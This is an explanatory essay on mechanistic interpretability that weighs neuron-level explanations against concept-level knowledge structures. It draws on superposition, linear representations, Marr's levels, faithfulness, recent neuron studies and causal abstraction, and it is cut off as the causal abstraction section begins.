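# Explaining a neural network by the structure of its knowledge instead of its neurons: the case for and against

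## Levels at which a neural network can be described

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Engineers choose its layout and training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these numbers, but can't tell just by reading them why it translated one sentence well and garbled the next. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain such behavior, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines a network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

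Researchers disagree about what a good explanation of a neural network should describe. Some want a weight-level mechanism, which describes the network's parameters, neurons and connections. Others want a knowledge structure, which describes the concepts the network uses, the relations among them and the steps that lead from one to another, without referring to particular neurons. Both groups accept that one system can have several true descriptions at different levels of detail.

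### Weights, layers and activations

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces every negative total with zero). The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of a layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

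Current language models are transformers, a design that alternates two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. The other kind, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its basic form as

Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

In the formula Δh = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, h is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function. The neurons that researchers argue about are mostly the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁). The network adds Δh back to h, so each component adds to a running total called the residual stream.

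After training, a neural network's weights stay fixed, while its activations change with every input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal 2022 note by Olah, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Someone reverse-engineering a compiled program has to work out which part of memory holds which variable, because an instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight determines how one activation affects another, so it can't be understood without knowing what both activations represent.

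### What one neuron responds to

It would be convenient if each neuron represented one concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. A neuron for "blue" would be strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation would push the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons don't behave this way. The best-known example, in an early image-recognition network named InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that distinct concepts activate it strongly and that changing its activation affects behaviour connected with each of them.

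The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores many more concepts than its layers have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. All three concepts remain readable as long as they seldom occur together, but if all three occur at once, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. Neither neuron represents a single concept, so the concepts would be hard to identify by inspecting the neurons one at a time.

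Evidence for superposition in real models comes largely from sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a very large dictionary. They have recovered millions of directions, many of them much easier to label than single neurons. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models. Sparse autoencoders can find readable directions even where there is no superposition, and Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

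In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its own classic examples. In Cammarata's view, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, and about another 7% have two related ones, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Some specialists were unimpressed. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood.

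The disagreement over whether neurons are polysemantic is partly about what counts as one concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by its inputs. The paper reports that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of a concept, but still finds some neurons that are polysemantic however those boundaries are drawn. Single neurons do often respond to inputs with no obvious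 connection, but superposition is a much less secure explanation for this than it seemed in 2023.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction φ in the network's activation space, which need not line up with any single neuron. Under this hypothesis, the size of the activation vector's projection onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activations makes the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. An early example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

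Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which a network represents every concept it uses as a direction in its activations, from a weak one, on which it represents some that way. The strong version is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and one type of recurrent network stores a word's position in concentric shells. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model doesn't rule out directions for other concepts or in other models. Results also depend on the test set. Accuracy with one well-known set of word vectors was 75% on one benchmark of analogy problems and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the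 data.

Even so, there are reasons to expect a good deal of linearity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that networks use many affine transformations (multiplying by a table of weights and adding a constant, as in W₁h + b₁), which can act on a concept stored along a direction with little distortion. Transformers also regularly rescale their activations, which may favour storing concepts as directions, because rescaling largely preserves them.

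The word "feature" causes confusion in this literature because it sometimes means a direction inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that the direction tracks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses philosophers' terms for the two, calling the internal item the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. A knowledge structure describes a network by its content, so it can stay the same when the vehicle changes from a neuron to a direction to a circle.

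### Marr's levels and Newell's

The standard terms for coarser and finer descriptions come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for analysing anything that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains these levels using the example of a calculator that works out 89 + 12 = 101.

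At the computational level, the calculator adds, and the theory of addition defines the right answer. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and what steps it takes. To add 89 and 12 in decimal notation, it could add 9 and 2 to get 11, write 1 and carry 1, then add 8, 1 and the carried 1 to get 10, which makes 101. In binary, it would add 1011001 and 0001100 to get 1100101. These algorithms are different but produce the same sums. At the implementation level, transistors switch currents, though the cogs of an old mechanical cash register could carry out the decimal procedure just as well. We therefore can't infer the algorithm from the fact that the calculator adds, or the hardware from the algorithm.

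Computer engineers already described their machines as a stack of levels, from electronic devices through logic circuits up to programs that manipulate symbols. Allen Newell added a knowledge level at the top in *The Knowledge Level*, his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which is usually cited in its 1982 journal version. A description at this level credits a system with goals and knowledge, and predicts its actions by one rule: if the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. For example, "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?" is a complaint at the knowledge level.

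| Level | Pocket calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Newell) | It knows what 89 and 12 come to | It knows that plural subjects take plural verbs |
| Computational (Marr) | It adds | It completes sentences grammatically |
| Algorithmic (Marr) | It adds column by column and carries | It finds the subject, identifies its number, then picks the matching verb |
| Implementation (Marr) | Transistors and currents | Weights, neurons, matrix multiplications, chips |

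Despite the similar name, a knowledge structure does not belong to Newell's knowledge level, because knowledge has no structure at that level. Newell explicitly leaves how a system holds what it knows, including its encodings and representations, to the symbol level below. For example, a calculator with a stored table of every sum and one that carries digits know the same things, so they have the same description at the knowledge level. An account that lists concepts, relations and steps also describes how the knowledge is organized and used, so it can be wrong in more ways. In Marr's scheme, such an account belongs to the algorithmic level.

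*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places a network's weights at the implementation level. Formally, there is essentially nothing left to find out about them. The algorithmic level is still obscure. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) observes that without some interpretation, one can only call the vectors the representations and the whole run of the network the algorithm, which is true but useless. Describing a network's knowledge structure requires both of the tasks the paper distinguishes: finding out what the vectors represent and finding out what operations the network performs on them.

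Circuits are harder to assign to one level. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that produces some behaviour, and Barez and colleagues allow its nodes to be either components, such as attention heads, or meaningful features. A list of heads and their connections describes the implementation. If we also specify what each node represents and what operation each connection performs, the description starts to resemble an algorithm. Much of the disagreement over high-level explanation is about how far a circuit can be accurately described as an algorithm.

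A trained network might have no algorithmic description much simpler than its weights. Newell insisted that a computer's levels are facts about the machine and not just ways of looking at it, since most arrangements of electronic parts can't be described as logic circuits at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about networks. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they say the whole enterprise of explaining networks depends on it. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation that researchers should seek. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true decomposition, since biologists treat both cells and organs as proper units of explanation and choose between them according to the purpose of the inquiry. That is a fair point about choosing a level, but it doesn't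 settle whether a description at the chosen level is correct.

### Two meanings of "categorical structure"

Writers who favour high-level explanation often speak of a model's categorical structure, a phrase with two unrelated meanings. In the everyday sense, it is how the model sorts things into kinds, such as spaniels and terriers under dogs, and dogs and cats under mammals. Researchers can look for this structure by checking which inputs the model treats alike and which kinds it nests inside others.

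The other sense comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics. A category there consists of objects and arrows between them. If an arrow f runs from A to B and an arrow g runs from B to C, the category must also contain a composite arrow g∘f from A to C. Composition must be associative, so that h∘(g∘f) equals (h∘g)∘f, and every object must have an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with others. A category in this sense doesn't have to sort anything. For the calculator, the objects might be pairs of numbers, single numbers and displayed digits, with "add" as an arrow from the first to the second and "display" as an arrow from the second to the third. Their composite is "add, then display". The category describes which processes can follow which, and when two routes give the same result. Category theorists use functors and commuting diagrams to compare one such system with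 another. A network could sort animals flawlessly without having any interesting structure of this kind, or could have such structure and sort animals badly.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Behavioural faithfulness means that an explanation produces the same outputs as the network when given the same inputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the internal steps to agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the extent to which, over some range of data, the intermediate states that the explanation gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer.

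Suppose a calculator key sums the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the circuitry does this by keeping a running total. Someone explains the key as "multiply n by n + 1, then halve".

The explanation gives the right answer for every n, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect, but it misdescribes how the machine gets that answer. For n = 4, the calculator passes through 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the steps in the explanation give 20 and then 10. Checking answers on an undisturbed machine would never expose this error. If somebody changes the running total from 6 to 7 before the last addition, however, the calculator displays 11, which the explanation cannot predict because it contains no running total.

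The comparison is harder for a neural network because an account in terms of concepts contains no activation vectors to compare. An account such as "It finds the subject, then its number" can be compared with a layer only through an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables the account names. Causal abstraction is the best-developed way of testing such maps by intervention. But the researcher chooses the map, and a flexible enough one might make an account fit a network that works differently. The question for concrete networks is therefore whether an account of their concepts, relations and steps can be true of their internal processing as well as their outputs, and what evidence would distinguish such an account from one that only predicts the outputs.

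## The argument for starting from the top, and the reply that neurons come first

Researchers can test an account of a network's concepts only after someone has proposed one. Some start at the top, with a property of the whole model such as honesty, and look for it in the activations. Others start with neurons and small circuits and try to build up to an explanation of the whole model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued for starting at the top and spending less on research into neurons and circuits.

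### The argument from complex systems

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Today's AI models are complex systems. They have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that no small group of parts has.
2. Scientists come to understand complex systems by starting with higher-level properties. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.
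3. A useful explanation has to fit in a person's head, but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Compressing them into a paragraph would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.
4. More than a decade of work on neurons and circuits has produced almost nothing that lasted.
5. Interpretability should therefore start from representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, and planners should assume that the mechanistic programme will fail.

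The evidence about the field's record consists of disappointing results. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear theme, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to quite different sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind made them a lower priority.

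The list also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. Some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they can't have shown much about what the network had learned. But saliency maps don't describe neurons or circuits, so their failure is weak evidence about whether neurons are a good place to start. High-level accounts also risk revealing little about what a network has learned, since any algorithm can provably be mapped to any network if the alignment map is flexible enough.

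The comparison with other sciences is selective too, because the approach that works for a complex system depends on the question. Meteorologists do work from the top, but molecular biologists traced sickle-cell disease to a change in one amino acid of haemoglobin, and nobody could have found that by studying patients' overall condition alone.

I think the argument from compression is the weakest part, because it applies equally to explanations in terms of concepts. These are also far shorter than the weights, so they will also leave out unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott can answer that safety work doesn't require a complete explanation, because engineers can measure and change a model's representations directly. That may be right, but it is an argument for controlling models without a complete explanation at any level. A large object also doesn't always need a large explanation. "An alphabetical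 list of names with a telephone number beside each" explains a phone book well, even though it contains none of the numbers.

### What complete recordings of a microprocessor revealed

Neuroscience offers better evidence against gathering low-level data and hoping that understanding will follow. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers already understood the chip, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against the right answer. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

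In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were essential to only one game because they help with a basic operation that one game needs and another doesn't. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this result that some transistors are specifically for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although those transistors had no special role in handling brightness. None of the methods recovered the chip's organisation as an engineer would describe it, with registers, an arithmetic unit and instructions.

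This counts against the idea that complete recordings are enough to explain a system, but it doesn't show that researchers should start at the top. The Donkey Kong mistake was to look among the parts for a category that made sense only for the whole machine, and a top-down search of a neural network can go wrong in the same way. The chip also has an excellent explanation that runs from transistors through logic gates to programs, but Jonas and Kording's analyses lacked the intermediate concepts.

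### Representation engineering

Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the top-down approach a name and a set of methods in *Representation Engineering* (2023). To look for honesty, for example, they gave a model pairs of prompts that differed in whether they called for honest or dishonest behaviour. They recorded a layer's activation vectors, h⁺ and h⁻, for each pair and used principal component analysis to find the direction v along which the differences h⁺ − h⁻ varied most. As with any concept direction, researchers can measure honesty by projecting new activations onto v, or try to change it by adding a multiple of v to them.

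Work in this style now covers much more than honesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples include making models forget hazardous knowledge, making them resist adversarial attacks and changing their values. Laboratories better known for bottom-up research also study concepts spread across many neurons. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic technique for identifying the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. By measuring and changing these representations, the researchers found reasoning that didn't appear in the model's output.

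Editing activations has a mixed record as a way of controlling models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that writing the request into the prompt steered models better than the activation-editing methods it tested. Activation editing is more fundamentally limited as an explanation, because finding a direction for honesty doesn't show how the model works out what is true or decides whether to report it. The direction might not even represent honesty, since the prompts used to find it also differ in the task they give the model. Representation engineering can supply some of the concepts in a knowledge structure, but other methods have to supply the relations and steps.

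### Whether different networks arrive at the same representations

The top-down approach would be more attractive if separately trained networks ended up with similar representations, because one explanation could cover many networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks, even when some learn from images and others from text.

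Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model a set of pictures and the language model their captions. For each item, they listed the nearest neighbours in each model's activation space and counted how many appeared on both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. But the highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

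Two models could also have similar neighbours without either being able to use the other's representations. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use each other's representations, with 12 language models from eight families. Suppose a recipient model reads "The capital of Germany is" and is about to answer "Berlin". The experimenters take another model's activation vector at the word "France", translate it, and replace the recipient's vector at "Germany" with it. If the recipient now answers "Paris", the transfer has worked.

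The translation is very simple:

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

In this formula, z_A is the vector from the donor, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average vectors, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and s is a number that adjusts the scale. Cheng and colleagues calculated R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts, then tested them on facts about other subjects. Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%. Replacing the recipient's vector with its own vector for "France" worked 55% of the time, so the translated vectors did about three quarters as well as the recipient's own. Control translations, such as random rotations, never did better than 2.2%.

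The map is too simple to create a relation between France and Germany that the donor lacks, because a rotation keeps all angles the same and a single change of scale multiplies every distance by the same amount. More flexible maps seldom did better. A small neural network beat the rotation in one pair out of 20 and did worse in 11.

This is good evidence that language models have a partly shared way of representing countries, books and other subjects of factual questions, but weaker evidence that they share a knowledge structure. The test used only facts that both models already knew, and all 12 models were language models, which probably learned from much of the same text. The test also left the recipient's later layers to look up the answer, so the two models might look it up by quite different steps. Research on modular addition is relevant to whether separately trained networks also share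 procedures.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the most vivid evidence against counting on convergence. It studies networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. Each picture comes from a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel shows that neuron's complete behaviour in the same way.

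Kumar and colleagues took the Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which makes many small changes to the weights to reduce the error. The two drawings look the same.

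The two networks look very different inside. In the network that people bred, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, the 12 layers before the output show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only at the end. Changing single weights in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes to the SGD network produced meaningless distortions.

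Kumar and colleagues call the untidy kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. In such a network, several disconnected mechanisms handle a single concept, such as symmetry (fractured), and mechanisms for unrelated concepts interfere with each other (entangled). They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each important regularity once and can vary separate features independently.

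The skulls illustrate the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. The explanation "It works out one side of the face and reuses it for the other" fits the output of both networks, apart from small asymmetries in the skull, but it describes the inside of only one. Interventions can tell the two apart, as with the calculator that keeps a running total. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point about fractured representations in general.

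One serious objection is that the SGD network might have a tidy organisation that doesn't line up with its neurons, since a concept can correspond to a direction that mixes many neurons. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to look along other directions, and changed weights in random combinations instead of one at a time. The SGD network still looked disorganised, and the bred one still produced sensible variations. These results make it unlikely that a simple rotation would reveal a tidy organisation in the SGD network, but they don't rule out every more complicated redescription.

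The SGD network also may have had no reason to learn symmetry, since it saw only one drawing and any function that gave the right colours was a perfect solution. The bred network came from a long line of networks in which people repeatedly chose the pictures they liked, and symmetry appeared in that line well before the skull did. A network that had to draw thousands of different faces might benefit much more from representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues suggest such experiments but didn't run them.

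Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got 10 every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. The model might have had separate machinery for adding stationery and animals, or it might have had one way of adding and misread the numbers in the list of birds. GPT-4 answered correctly, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from this whether its arithmetic had become unified or just covered more cases. The skull networks, which draw the same image with different internal structures, are also a reason not to infer too much about organisation from outputs.

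Later work suggests that gradient descent can find tidier solutions under some conditions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that the share of random starting points leading to a well-organised solution depends on the network's width and depth, and peaks at a particular combination. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues changed the training instead. The team, which includes two members of the skull study, added a second network that learns to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. Some networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more symmetrical neurons, but the results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

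We have to examine a network to find out whether it has a tidy knowledge structure, because a network that does its task well may lack one, and a network trained by SGD may still have one.

### Short rules and understandable rules

There is a more theoretical reason to expect high-level structure, which is that rules that work on new examples tend to be short. Suppose we fix a binary code for writing down rules before seeing any data, with no complete rule forming the beginning of another. If a rule of L bits then fits n independent random examples perfectly, with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

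(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.7% for a rule of 100 bits and about 69% for one of 10,000 bits. Intuitively, there are so few short rules that a bad one is very unlikely to fit all the data by luck, but so many long rules that some bad ones will.

The formula gives only an upper limit on error, so a long rule might still have low error. But Sheppard and colleagues found some experimental evidence linking compressibility to generalisation. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks often show grokking, meaning they fit the training examples long before they get new ones right. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the median network took 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the most effective pressure towards compressible activations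 cut this to 8,000.

This isn't a clean test of the idea. Without weight decay, the same pressure reduced the median time to generalise from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, but two of the eight networks didn't generalise within the time allowed. A different version worked for only one network in eight. In some setups, an untrained compressing network with random weights also made generalisation two or three times as fast. Part of the benefit might therefore come from any narrow bottleneck, even if the second network hasn't found a real regularity.

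People may not be able to understand even a very short rule, because its length depends on the code we write it in. The rule may also fail to separate the concepts we care about. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed way to draw one skull might have no separate control for the jaw, because drawing a single picture doesn't require moving the jaw.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture of explanatory optimism would fill this gap if it were true. Some encouraging evidence comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a system that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on positions that called for those concepts. But the study was small, its participants were exceptional players, and humans already had centuries of chess theory.

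Geoffrey Hinton makes the pessimistic case. In a passage that Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, he argues that if simple rules for recognising pedestrians existed, people would have solved the problem long ago. This is a good argument against simple rules, but optimism doesn't require them, since a person might be able to follow every step of an explanation thousands of pages long. Such an explanation might not be useful, though, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think an explanation should ideally need only a person's short-term memory. I see no strong reason to believe the conjecture about everything a large model knows. It seems much safer for particular skills, where we can propose an explanation and check it.

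### Olah's reply: low-level work as a foundation

Chris Olah, who helped found Anthropic and the field of mechanistic interpretability, set out the opposing position in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), two years before Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. He agreed that much of the interesting work would happen at higher levels. The dispute is over how to tell whether a high-level claim is true.

Olah worries that a top-down search will find evidence for almost any plausible idea, because a large network computes so many things that correlate with it. For example, an image model might have a dog-head detector in one layer, while the layer before has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for a whole head. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations) can combine the outputs of the snout, fur and eye detectors to predict dog heads very accurately. A researcher looking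 for dog heads would therefore wrongly conclude that the earlier layer already has a detector for them.

Intervening might not reveal the mistake. Pushing the earlier layer along the probe's direction would strengthen the signals for snout, fur and eyes, and the next layer would then detect a dog's head, just as the mistaken account predicts. To find the error, a researcher would have to change the snout and fur signals separately, which requires knowing they exist.

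Claims about small circuits can be precise enough to check by mathematical reasoning. Olah hopes to use them as an "epistemic foundation" for claims about larger structures. Programmers likewise don't think in machine instructions, but they can read them when they need to settle what a program does. A low-level theory can also show where a high-level one will fail. The ideal gas law, for example, works well until the gas condenses, and predicting condensation requires a more detailed theory.

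The foundation might also make large models less overwhelming than the argument from compression implies. Olah points to families of features that differ in one respect, such as curve detectors for different angles, or language-model neurons for a particular word in a particular language. Someone who understands a family's pattern doesn't have to learn every member separately, just as a database with millions of entries can be understandable.

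I find Olah more convincing on checking claims than on where to start. Olah concedes that a high-level theory doesn't need a low-level one first, since biologists studied heredity before they knew that DNA carried it. In the skull study, the idea that a network might reuse one side for the other came from looking at the whole picture, and looking at the neurons showed which network did so. But the low-level foundation was far from finished in 2023. Olah expected superposition to be an obstacle, especially in language models, so recent claims about readable neurons matter to this argument.

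### The 2026 findings on neurons

Cammarata claims that most neurons have one main function, based partly on a new look at image models. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If so, the original neurons were hard to interpret because of poor design and weak tools, not because networks generally need to pack unrelated concepts together.

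When a neuron responds to several things, Cammarata often finds a history that connects them. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate also depends on how many weak activations one counts.

Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired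 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Predicting activations is a better test of a description than asking whether it sounds right, because a vague or mistaken description should lead to poor predictions.

Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, so researchers may not need a second network to trace circuits. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

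Readable neurons also have practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

This argument is compatible with concepts being directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers probably pack many features into the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not into the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, both sides could be right about different parts of the network.

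The main difficulty is now the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous study by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looked less sparse after inneratom-ai included an expert that is always active. The same rule then kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%.

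Nobody can understand an answer by reading 286,000 descriptions for every token, however accurate each one is, so Hendrycks and Hiscott still have a strong argument on this point. The new findings weaken their case that neurons are too confusing to study, but even a complete catalogue of neurons would need a higher-level account to organise it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that part of interpretability's original purpose was to anticipate problems, including in situations unlike the training data. Accurate descriptions of what neurons do on ordinary text don't guarantee that we can anticipate those problems.

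Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has taken a third position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues said they had moved away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods first and judge progress by results on measurable tasks. This allows work at any level, from single neurons to a conversation with the model. The truth of an explanation also matters less under this approach, because a probe that reliably detects deception counts as a success even if nobody knows which steps in the network it tracks.

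## A same-or-different task: matching a network to an algorithm

To claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers need to show that the network's steps match the algorithm's, which a working probe alone does not establish. One of the clearest attempts to show this involves a small network and a puzzle that psychologists had already tried on children, chimpanzees and pigeons.

### The puzzle and the algorithm proposed for it

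In the hierarchical equality task, a participant sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one. If letters stand for objects, the answer is "yes" for AABB and ABCD, and "no" for ABCC.

The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons and other primates have not. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees need help from explicit symbols to do it. Some researchers concluded that such tasks require symbols and rules, and that neural networks would fail on objects they hadn't seen before. Networks in fact handled new objects well, which left the question of how they do it.

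The algorithm that psychologists had in mind makes three comparisons:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

A₁ to A₄ are the four objects, B₁ and B₂ record whether each pair matches, and C is the answer, with 1 for "yes". An engineer could build this from three XNOR gates, circuits that output 1 when their two inputs are equal.

Other algorithms give exactly the same answers. For example, an algorithm could store the first object and do all the comparing in a single final step. As with the calculator that keeps a running total, we can tell such algorithms apart only by changing something in the middle of the computation.

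### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction makes this idea precise by treating the network and the algorithm as causal models. Each model consists of variables and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. The network's variables are its neurons, and the algorithm's are A₁ to A₄, B₁, B₂ and C.

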